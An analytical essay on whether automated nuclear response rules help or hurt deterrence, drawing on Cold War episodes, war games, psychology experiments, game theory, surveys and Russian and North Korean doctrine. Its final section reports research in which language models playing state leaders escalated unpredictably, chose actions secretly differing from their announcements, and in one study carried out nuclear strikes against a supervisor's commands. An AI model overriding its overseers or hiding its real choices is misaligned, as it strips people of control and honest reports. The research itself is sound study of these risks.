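Sometimes the reason a leader departs from a plan depends on what he knew when he made it. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump approved a strike and then called it off. He said he had asked how many people would die, heard an estimate of 150, and thought this out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He may have changed his mind because the estimate was important new information, or he may have already had it when he approved the strike and then had second thoughts.

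Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes two cases from 1983 in which officers set doctrine aside. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, received a sensor warning of five incoming American missiles. He did not recommend retaliation because he reasoned that a real attack would be far larger. That November, the Soviet Union readied real nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, realised that the exercise had alarmed the Soviets and advised against matching their preparations.

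Both men had good reasons, so these cases are better examples of judgment than of lost nerve. But they were interpreting a warning, and neither was a leader backing out of a response he had chosen. Brookings also picked cases that ended well and concedes that people will not always show restraint.

### What happens in war games

War games let researchers watch officials face the same kind of choice more than once. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of political-military games played by American officials and officers during the Cold War. In a typical game, separate teams represented the United States and its opponents, and after each round of decisions a control group told them what had happened. Pauly found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents that had none, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully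 explain their reluctance.

For much of this period American strategy relied on threats to use nuclear weapons early, so the players were often more cautious than the doctrine called for. This fits the idea that people who approve a frightening plan will not want to carry it out, but the evidence is indirect because the players had not usually written down beforehand what they personally would do.

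In the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, by contrast, players stuck to the plans. The game used actual American war plans, and the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly took part. By Paul Bracken's account in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), it escalated into a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people in the first exchanges. The players found out where the plans led without anyone being harmed, which is a good argument for playing such games before programming a response rule into a machine.

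Officials can also disagree about how to respond to the same scenario. Fred Kaplan reports in *The Bomb* (2020) that the Obama administration played out a scenario in which Russia invaded a Baltic state, began losing to NATO's conventional forces, and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at them. A group of deputies decided to respond with conventional force and diplomatic pressure. About a month later, their cabinet-level bosses considered the same scenario and chose a nuclear strike on Belarus, a Russian ally that had played no part in the attack.

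Neither group was breaking a promise, and two meetings are a very small sample. But if the deputies had drafted a binding rule, the principals would have inherited one they disagreed with, even if nobody had panicked or learned anything new. A new government could also inherit a rule it disagreed with.

Wargame players also know that nobody will die. This may make them more willing to escalate than they would be in a real crisis, or it may lead them to act as prudently as they would like to be. Pauly's evidence cannot show which effect is larger.

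### Predicting one's own behaviour

Experiments can compare predictions with outcomes much more directly. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later. When the snack was due at a time of day when they would be hungry, 78 per cent of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56 per cent of those who had recently eaten. When it was due at a time when they would be full, the figures were 42 and 26 per cent. The workers allowed for their future hunger, but being hungry when they chose still made them more likely to pick an unhealthy snack.

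George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (2003) modeled this pattern in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*. In their model, a person's forecast of how something will feel is a weighted average of how it really will feel and how it would feel now, with weight α on the present. If α is 0, she predicts perfectly, and if it is 1, she assumes her tastes will never change.

Suppose sinking a cutter feels to the minister in spring like a loss of 10, but will feel like a loss of 50 when she has to decide. If α is 0.5, she expects it to feel like 30. If α is 0.8, she expects 18. In the earlier example, a vessel that always fires was better than a minister who always cancels only if the loss was below 19. So the more biased minister would approve the rule and the less biased one would reject it. The model predicts only that in spring she will underestimate how much her feelings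 will change, and it can't be used to judge which feeling is wiser.

Strong emotion produces similar errors. In *The Heat of the Moment* (2006), Dan Ariely and Loewenstein asked 35 male students about their likely sexual behaviour while the students were either calm or aroused. The students rated, on a 100-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they didn't know. The average was 88 when they were calm and 69 when they were aroused. The study didn't check these answers against the students' actual behaviour.

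*The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (Leaf Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2012) describes three experiments on embarrassment. People overestimated their willingness to perform in public for money when the performance was hypothetical or some way off. Making them feel fear beforehand reduced that willingness. If the same holds for war, ministers will approve bolder rules when things are calm than they would after a frightening briefing.

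People also misjudge how they will act towards someone with authority over them. Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women to imagine a job interviewer putting sexually harassing questions to them. Sixty-eight per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged such interviews, none of the women refused. Stanley Milgram found a larger gap in his obedience experiments. All 110 people he asked said that they would stop giving electric shocks to a protesting stranger before the end, but 26 of the 40 men in an early version went on to the highest level. (The shocks were fake.)

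These last two results complicate the case for binding. They suggest that people in tense situations often do what is expected of them, and in a crisis that may be the planned response. An officer who is sure she would question a bad order may well carry it out.

Intentions do have some effect on behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing what people intended to do, mostly about health and other everyday matters. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour then changed by 0.36, about half as much.

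### From students to presidents

Unlike a student or an office worker choosing a snack, a president deciding about war has advisers, staff who rehearse plans, and sometimes several days to think. Any of these might help him predict more accurately what he will later want.

Practice helps most when people find out quickly whether they were right. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* gives the example of weather forecasters, who predict rain well because they do it often and soon see the result, but do worse with rare events such as tornadoes. This fits Danks's view that people are bad at predicting what they will want in new situations. An exercise can teach a president the procedure for a nuclear crisis, but it may not show him how afraid he will be.

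The article also doubts some leaders' advisers, because rulers with few checks on their power tend to choose loyal subordinates who seldom tell them they are wrong. Past success also teaches these rulers to trust their instincts. In simulated war games, overconfident players were more likely to attack. This evidence concerns misjudging one's chances of winning rather than one's future wishes, but advisers who keep quiet would leave either mistake uncorrected.

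Kennedy did better than most at getting honest advice. He told his advisers to debate the alternatives without him and to take as long as they needed. Even so, by McNamara's account, a majority favoured an air attack on 16 October and still did on the 21st, after five days of argument. The delay was still useful, because at the later meeting Kennedy asked General Walter Sweeney, who would have led the strike, whether his aircraft could destroy all the missiles, and Sweeney said he could not promise it. McNamara felt at once that they would begin with the quarantine.

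## Would an adversary believe that the response is automatic?

Kennedy could put off deciding about the *Graznyy* because he could reach the captains on the quarantine line by radio. In *When Speed Kills*, a 2019 article on autonomous weapons, the political scientist Michael Horowitz imagines the same blockade of Cuba enforced by autonomous ships, which are programmed to fire on any vessel that crosses the line. Washington tells Moscow about the program. If the Soviet leaders believe this, they have nothing to gain by pleading with Kennedy and must turn their ships round to avoid being fired on.

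But the Soviets would have little reason to believe that the response was automatic. Their sailors could photograph the American ships, count the guns and see that nobody was on deck, but they could not inspect the program that controlled the ships. A government would make the same announcement whether it had really automated its ships or kept an officer in Virginia who could cancel the response. In Kahn's version of chicken, the other driver sees the steering wheel fly past, whereas Moscow would have only Washington's word that the response could not be stopped.

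Inspection would do little to convince an adversary that the response is automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz think a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, for fear that the enemy would find a weakness in it. A state that did share it could still run a different program, or send the ship a new one by radio later. It could remove the ship's aerials to show that it can't do this, but a ship has many places to hide a receiver. Leys notes that commanders may want to cut autonomous weapons off from wireless links anyway, to keep hackers out.

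In an essay published by the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), the roles are reversed, and uncrewed vessels try to get through a blockade, daring the other side to fire first. A vessel that nobody can recall would suit this purpose best, because remote operators would leave the owner some room to back down. In a crisis, the blockading navy may be unable to tell whether a vessel can be recalled, and the owner may lie about it.

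### What a slightly blurred view does to a commitment

An adversary usually has some information from spies, satellites and intercepted messages, and most of it is right. But the economist Kyle Bagwell found in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even slight noise, meaning error in what the second player sees of the first player's move, eliminates the advantage of moving first. A commitment that an adversary sees fairly well can therefore be worth much less than one it sees perfectly.

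*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example with numbers that also fit the patrol vessel. The ministers either load the firing rule or secretly leave it out, and the neighbour then stays away or crosses. Each cell lists the ministers' payoff first.

| | Neighbour stays away | Neighbour crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers load the rule | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
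| Ministers leave it out | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the neighbour does, the ministers get 1 more by leaving the rule out, perhaps because the vessel then can't shoot anyone by mistake. The neighbour prefers to cross the line only if the rule is absent. When the neighbour can see the program perfectly, the ministers load the rule, the neighbour stays away, and the ministers get 5. If they left the rule out, the neighbour would cross and the ministers would get 4.

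Suppose the neighbour relies on a spy who is right 99 times in 100, and everybody expects the ministers to load the rule. If the spy reports that the rule isn't there, the neighbour, certain that it is, assumes the spy is mistaken and stays away. Since the neighbour stays away whatever the spy reports, the ministers can leave the rule out and get 6. The neighbour can work this out too, so it has no grounds for being certain. If both sides act predictably, the only stable outcome is that the ministers leave the rule out and the neighbour crosses. The ministers then get 4, the same as if they had never been able to commit themselves.

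The argument depends on both sides acting predictably. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that if players can leave some choices to chance, Bagwell's game always has another stable outcome, which is close to full commitment when the noise is small. With these numbers, the ministers load the rule 99 per cent of the time. The neighbour stays away when the spy reports the rule and crosses about half the time when he reports no rule. A report of no rule is now worth reading, because it is equally likely to be a true report of a rare bluff or a false report of a real rule. The ministers average about 4.99, so they lose almost nothing. The threat has to be hollow sometimes, because a neighbour that never doubted it would never check.

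Turocy also computes a third stable outcome, in which the ministers load the rule only 1 per cent of the time and average about 4.01. So with an excellent spy, theory alone does not settle whether the commitment works. If the spy is right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, only the outcome without commitment remains. (A spy who is right less often than that is useful again, because the neighbour can believe the opposite of his reports.) Three-quarters is a demanding standard for a spy reporting the contents of a foreign ship's computer.

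Even a small cost of observing a commitment can undermine it as much as noise does. *The Fragility of Commitment*, by John Morgan and Felix Várdy, shows that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a little to observe the first player's move, the outcome is the same as if the move could not be observed. The second player has no reason to pay to learn what it already knows.

In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (2014), Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to the assumption that the neighbour would "already know" what the ministers have done. These results require the neighbour to be certain of it without having looked. A real neighbour is unsure how rational the ministers are, what they want and what they expect, so it has a reason to look, and the ministers then have a reason to give it something to see. Giovanni Maggi's *The Value of Commitment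 with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (1999) covers one such case, in which the first player knows something about itself that the other doesn't. For example, the ministers might know how badly an accident would hurt them at the next election. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer explain that the neighbour then learns something new from the spy's report, and commitment can regain its value.

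Laboratory evidence also favours the critics. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller had people play four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. When the noise was low, the second players tended to trust the signal, and the first players exploited this by committing themselves. In a separate experiment by Morgan and Várdy, commitment kept its value when the cost of looking was low and lost it when the cost was high. An adversary may also be able to pay for a more precise signal. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (2024) finds that commitment can keep its full value in a contest where the second player chooses how much to spend on precision.

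Bagwell's critics seem to be right about slight noise. But I think the noise around a secret military program is more than slight, and the players in these experiments knew how reliable their signals were, whereas a government has to guess. Bagwell's model also makes the ministers' problem look easier than it is, because it assumes that the first player cannot take back its move. Ministers can delete a rule the day after they load it, so even a perfectly reliable spy would have to check every day.

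### A threat to British voters and MPs

No state has openly used an automated system to win a nuclear crisis, so researchers have had to use hypothetical ones. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, presented a scenario set in 2030 to two samples of the British public and one of members of parliament. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, which Britain has promised to defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

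One version of the scenario left the final decision to Putin. In the other, he announced that Russian artificial intelligence would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and that a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the automated version, they also confirmed that the system was on.

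The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Fear of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No difference, about 39% in both versions | About 9 points higher | No significant difference |

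In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed using missiles or strike aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the ordinary one. In both versions, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing Putin's red line. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's promise to Estonia and to some respondents' suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

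The 2024 survey of the public left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, since a real system might well include an override. This made the two versions more alike. The effect on the threat's credibility remained, but the effect on willingness to back down could no longer be distinguished from chance. Some of the original threat's force seems to have come from telling people outright that no human could stop it.

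The MPs, who read this milder wording, thought Russia no more likely to carry out a threat if it was automated, but they were less willing to defy an automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with it, and this extra doubt about a catastrophe may have made some of them cautious. Or they may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily if the MPs could point to something as unprecedented as an automatic launch system.

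Another possibility is that the MPs noticed what the researchers were testing. Because they had only 117 MPs, Schwartz and Horowitz showed each one both versions in random order, so anyone could see that the study was about automation. They cite research finding that this design usually works well. An MP who wanted to be helpful would presumably also have rated the automated threat as more credible, and the MPs did not do that. Of the two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz give, I find the one about voters more natural because it doesn't require any difference in belief, but the survey can't distinguish between them.

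*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, gives more attention to a third kind of threat, in which Russia warned NATO off without explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons. Both explicit nuclear threats, the automated and the ordinary one, were more credible and more effective than this vague warning. But compared with the vague warning, the automated threat also made the public see Russia as more dangerous, favour more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly. The 2026 article reports no such differences between the automated threat and the ordinary nuclear one, so these reactions may come from making an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it is automated.

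None of these surveys shows that an adversary would believe the response is automatic, because their scenarios start after the spy has returned with a definite answer.

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this, and add that if automated threats work, states have a reason to pretend they have automated their response. They suggest several reasons an adversary could still believe the claim. A leader who announces the system in public stakes his reputation on it. A state that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to have built one. A state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone next time. They also argue that an adversary need not be certain, only worried enough to consider giving way.

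In the patrol vessel example, a chance of gunfire above 1 in 11 kept the neighbour away, so almost ten of every eleven such announcements could be bluffs and the neighbour would still respect them. But the neighbour had little to gain from crossing, whereas NATO would be abandoning an ally by backing down. Many Britons surveyed were ready to defy the threat even when told that their own intelligence services had confirmed it. The surveys did not vary how sure respondents were that the system existed, so nobody knows how quickly the nine-point effect shrinks as doubt grows.

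### Whether any government would hand over the decision

An adversary may also reason that no sane leader would automate a nuclear response. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes this case. It repeats the objections about false data and lack of experience that critics had raised against an American dead hand, and adds that American law calls for keeping a human in the loop. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen beforehand, so armed forces need AI less to find them than to find targets in a fast-moving conventional war. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

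The argument rests mainly on the claim that politicians who reach the top of a government trust their own judgment and would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. If that is right, an adversary should ignore any claim that a launch would be automatic.

Schwartz and Horowitz agree with AI Frontiers that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use, but their views on autocrats differ. AI Frontiers expects authoritarian rulers to be even less willing than elected ones to delegate a decision to a person or a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim of automation may be more believable from a ruler who is known to distrust his own officers. I don't think these views conflict. A dictator may want to make the decision himself but prefer a machine to his generals if he can't, in which case he would want the machine to take over only once he was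 dead or cut off.

Perimeter, designed to work if the high command went silent, fits this. It also shows a gap in the AI Frontiers argument. That argument is largely about artificial intelligence that learns from data, but a fixed rule applied to seismometer readings needs no training data.

Wargames offer a better test of whether people would choose to delegate. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) on a game in which 580 players, working in teams, handled a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team knew that hackers could get into its own nuclear command system, and whether it could hack its opponent's. Knowing about a weakness in their own system encouraged players to pre-delegate or automate the response. The games gave little support to the common fear that a state which doubts its own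 systems will use its weapons before it loses them.

Schneider and colleagues worried less about this than about players who trusted their own hacking tools and therefore planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. The players were not heads of government, so the games cannot show that a president would hand over the decision, but they are evidence against the view that nobody would.

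The players delegated because they feared that an order might not get through, not to stop themselves from backing down. Eisenhower and the Soviet Union had the same fear. An adversary judging a claim of automatic launch could therefore start by asking what the other state is afraid of. If a government has vulnerable communications and fears a strike on its leaders, its claim to have automated retaliation for that strike is fairly easy to believe, because it would want to retaliate and may have no other way to make sure that it does. The Estonian scenario is harder to believe, because Putin would be alive, in touch with his forces, and committing himself to a nuclear war over another country's territory.

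Still, Russia's claim would be the hardest to dismiss among the major powers. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, while Russia has not.

### Russia's secret and Medvedev's joke

The American analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter in the *New York Times* in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the terms of Bagwell's game, Moscow had committed to a rule and then tried to keep its adversary from observing it. Secrecy suits a system meant to reassure the side that built it, but the system can't deter an adversary who doesn't know about it.

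Perimeter may be a better signal now than it was then, because an adversary that knows Russia once built such a system has less reason to dismiss a claim that it has built another.

On 31 July 2025 Medvedev, by then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, came close to making such a claim. He and President Trump had been trading insults over Trump's deadline for Russia to end the war in Ukraine. Trump had mocked the "dead economies" of Russia and India and warned Medvedev to watch his words. Medvedev replied on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. He said, with heavy irony, that it does not exist in nature.

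The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than just words. He didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or only ran on nuclear power. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down, saying that American submarines were always on duty and that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

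Medvedev's post committed Russia to almost nothing. He named no event that would trigger a launch, did not claim that anyone had switched the system on, and has no authority to order a launch himself. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether automated threats work, but it does show that an American president may answer even a sarcastic one with a show of force instead of a concession. That response was about as hard to verify as the threat, because it involved submarines, which operate out of sight.

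### North Korea's law and its constitution

North Korea has come closer than any other state to announcing an automatic nuclear response. The two relevant texts, a law of September 2022 and a revised constitution that became public in May 2026, are easy to confuse.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un, as president of State Affairs, "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. A command organisation whose members he appoints helps him make and carry out decisions about them. If an attack endangers this command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under an operation plan decided in advance, against the hostile forces, including their command and the place where the attack began.

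The law sets a response rule, with an event and an action, but does not specify who or what would launch. "Automatically" could mean that a computer fires the missiles, or that officers with standing orders fire them without waiting to hear from Kim. The official English text fits either reading and doesn't mention a machine. The trigger is also vague. An enemy might put the command system "in danger" by killing Kim, bombing a communications centre while he was safe elsewhere, or perhaps hacking the system.

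Article 89 of North Korea's constitution now places command of the nuclear forces explicitly with Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The article does not provide for an automatic launch, at least as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). The institute's own commentary says the chairman "should" delegate, which would make the clause close to an instruction, but its translation says "may", and the North Korea specialists at 38 North also read delegation as optional in their *Quick Take*.

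Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the first time that North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with its nuclear command. 38 North thinks it highly probable that nothing has changed, since devolved authority had most likely existed for years and was in the 2022 law. The wording of that law better supports the institute's view, because it says that the command organisation assists Kim and does not mention him delegating the authority to decide. But a strike without a fresh order from Kim requires somebody or something to be able to launch without him, so 38 North is probably right about what the law implied in practice.

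Together, the texts describe a leader who keeps authority over every decision while he can exercise it, may delegate it to a body he has appointed, and has promised a strike under a prepared plan if an enemy attacks the command system. This arrangement resembles Eisenhower's instructions, with the large difference that North Korea has published it.

The threat is aimed at South Korea, which has openly planned precision strikes on North Korea's missile launchers and leadership under concepts called "Kill Chain" and "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation". A single successful strike on Kim might once have stopped a nuclear reply. North Korea is also spreading its weapons over more mobile launchers, and the institute notes that units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the centre. Kim therefore has a strong reason to arrange for a launch without him, which makes the threat more believable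 than the text alone would.

He has an equally strong reason not to delegate. Officers who can launch without his order could do so when he doesn't want them to, and a dictator has to think about what else they might do with that power. A law does not bind him much, since nobody in North Korea could hold him to it. He could proclaim the arrangement and still keep every launch code himself. The institute considers it unclear whether he would delegate in practice.

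A South Korean planner who wanted to kill Kim would have to take the threat seriously even if he thought it was probably a bluff, because the consequences of being wrong would be so severe. Suppose instead that he planned to destroy one communications bunker while Kim was alive and could still reach his forces by other means. The 2022 law, read literally, calls for a nuclear strike in that case too. But Kim could stop the strike if he had kept a way to do so, and he would know that going ahead might mean the end of his state. The planner would have good reason to doubt that Kim had given up that choice, and no way to check.

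## Can leaders foresee what their own systems will do?

A government can know every line of its own response rule and still not know what will happen once the system is running. The sensors may report an attack that nobody has made. An event may fit the rule even though the people who wrote it never imagined such an event, or two states' systems may react to each other in a way that neither state expected. A system that learned its behaviour from data may also respond differently when someone rewords its instructions. These surprises add to leaders' failure to predict their own wishes, and they can happen even when no adversary is trying to exploit the rule.

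### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite network called Oko, built to detect the hot exhaust of missiles leaving American silos, signalled one launch and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker near Moscow, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) recounts that he reported a malfunction instead.

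Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack. He also knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launches and that the Soviet Union had rushed Oko into service. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. The cause turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unusual angle, which the software misidentified as missile exhaust.

Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That is hard to judge, because his superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader would all have had to believe the warning too, and radar would soon have shown an empty sky. A response rule wired directly to Oko would have had none of these later stages. (Perimeter's designers avoided the problem by making it wait for nuclear explosions.)

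A hypothetical example shows why such a warning is hard to turn into a rule. Suppose a system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000. In quiet times, the chance of an attack on a given night might be one in a million, so about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, the chance might be one in 1,000, so about 10 of every 11 alarms would be real. A program that responds to the alarm alone would act the same way in both cases. Its designers could add political tension as a condition, but someone would have to measure it, and tension was already high during the false alarm of September 1983.

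A future Petrov might also have too much faith in the software, and so be less likely to suspect an error. Horowitz expects people to trust new technology too much while it is fashionable, and perhaps too little later, when it has improved.

### A launch on schedule

The Vandenberg launch, a scheduled Atlas test that went ahead during the Cuban crisis, involved no sensor failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered the details for his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, and Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes his account. When the alert began, the missile was already waiting for a test flight later that week. Crews fitted nuclear warheads to the nine missiles at the launch sites around it but left this one with its test payload. They fired it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October.

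The launch had been approved before the crisis, and apparently nobody reconsidered it once the crisis began. Michael Krepon allowed in Arms Control Wonk that the base commander might have wanted to send Moscow a message. Sagan disagrees, saying in Bowlus's *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’* that "This was mindlessness". He does not know whether Soviet intelligence noticed the launch. Luckily, the Soviet Union did not yet have early-warning satellites.

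The instruction to launch on a certain day is about as simple as a response rule can be, and the staff carried it out correctly. The people who wrote it could have added "unless there is a crisis", but only if they had considered that a crisis might occur. The patrol vessel's rule also lacks an exception for a situation that its writers did not foresee.

Organisations can learn to make such exceptions, but this one was slow to do so. Sagan found that nobody investigated the launch and that nothing changed afterwards. In 2013 and 2022, however, officials postponed tests at Vandenberg during periods of tension with North Korea and Russia because they did not want anyone to mistake a test for an attack.

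### Two rules on one ladder

Suppose the patrol vessel's owner and its neighbour both let machines choose their replies at sea. The possible actions form a ten-step ladder, from one ship following another (step 1) to one state firing missiles at the other's ports (step 10). The neighbour moves first, at step 1.

Suppose the neighbour moves first, at step 1, and the owner's program always answers one step above the neighbour's last move. If the neighbour's program follows the same rule, the replies go 2, 3, 4 and so on, and the ninth is at step 10. If the neighbour's program only matches the owner's last move, the replies go 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on, and they reach step 10 at the seventeenth. If the neighbour's program answers one step lower, the replies alternate between steps 2 and 1 forever.

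The owner's program is the same in all of these cases. Its engineers could show the ministers that it never responds more than one step above the last provocation, which sounds proportionate. But they could not say whether the exchange would end in a missile strike, because that depends on the neighbour's rule, which the neighbour has good reason to keep secret.

A cautious program has the same problem. A program that only matches its opponent will stay at step 1 if the other side also only matches, but it will follow a climbing opponent to the top.

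Two programs that match each other's moves can still escalate if their sensors are imperfect. Suppose each side misreads one move in ten as one step higher than it was. Each mistake raises the level by a step, which the other side then matches, so the two reach the top level after about 90 replies on average. That would take three months at one reply a day, and someone would presumably notice, but it would take only nine seconds at ten replies a second.

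### The crash of 6 May 2010

Something like this happened in the US stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, after an American fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the main index of US shares. According to a report by the US regulators the SEC and the CFTC, the program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly began reselling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers who would keep the contracts were left. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. At its lowest, the Dow Jones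 index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent.

The fund's rule was reasonable on an ordinary day, when heavy trading means that many people want to buy. It failed because other programs had made heavy trading an unreliable sign of demand. Scharre's *Army of None* calls the military counterpart a "flash war".

The comparison fails in some important ways. The exchange had authority over all the traders, and it automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. No one has that kind of authority over two hostile navies, and a sinking cannot be undone. A worried trader could also switch off his program and stop trading safely, while a ship that stops responding may be the next to be hit. In other respects the military case is less alarming. Thousands of traders were reacting to the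 same prices that day, whereas a confrontation at sea might involve a handful of systems, and ships take hours to move. The danger is greatest with systems that act as fast as trading programs, such as cyber weapons, missile defences and drones already within range of each other.

A wargame run by the American research organisation RAND gives some support to the worry. It was part of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory study of conventional conflicts in which both people and machines make decisions. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, much as Sacks suggested a state might. A player who does this also gives up some control over what happens next.

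RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. In the ladder example, a program that responds only to the other side's last action would miss a phone call offering to talk. The game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although players did not necessarily take a switch to uncrewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment to an ally. All of this comes from one game, which shows that such escalation can happen in play but is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a real crisis.

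### Language models as leaders

The programs in the ladder example had rules that someone could read. A language model, which learns to write from huge amounts of text, has no such rules, so researchers can only find out what it will do by trying it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues ran simulated conflicts with five models of the time. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which nuclear strikes went ahead against a supervisor's commands.

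In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose what it would actually do. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

About 70 per cent of the models' actions matched what they had announced, but only 50 per cent of Gemini's did. Claude's actions matched 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels 70 per cent were more aggressive than announced. The game allowed bluffing, so a mismatch was not a malfunction. A government that could read its model's private reasoning would have had some warning, but one that relied on the public announcement would have had no more than its enemy.

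GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. In open-ended games it was restrained, rarely used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield), and lost every game to the other models. In games with a deadline it used these weapons every time and won three-quarters of its games. A ministry that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it was a cautious adviser. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

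The game also included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one. Only that player knew it was unintended. Three players reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen a campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". It had already escalated so far that one accident was enough to turn the campaign into all-out nuclear war.

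In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson expected similar results but at first did not get them. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let the players set their own goals. The states avoided war, even when one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. They exchanged nuclear strikes only when the researchers told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players invent moves, so they can't say which difference mattered. If the assigned goal caused the escalation, a minister could make a peaceful system dangerous by adding a sentence that sounds like ordinary policy.

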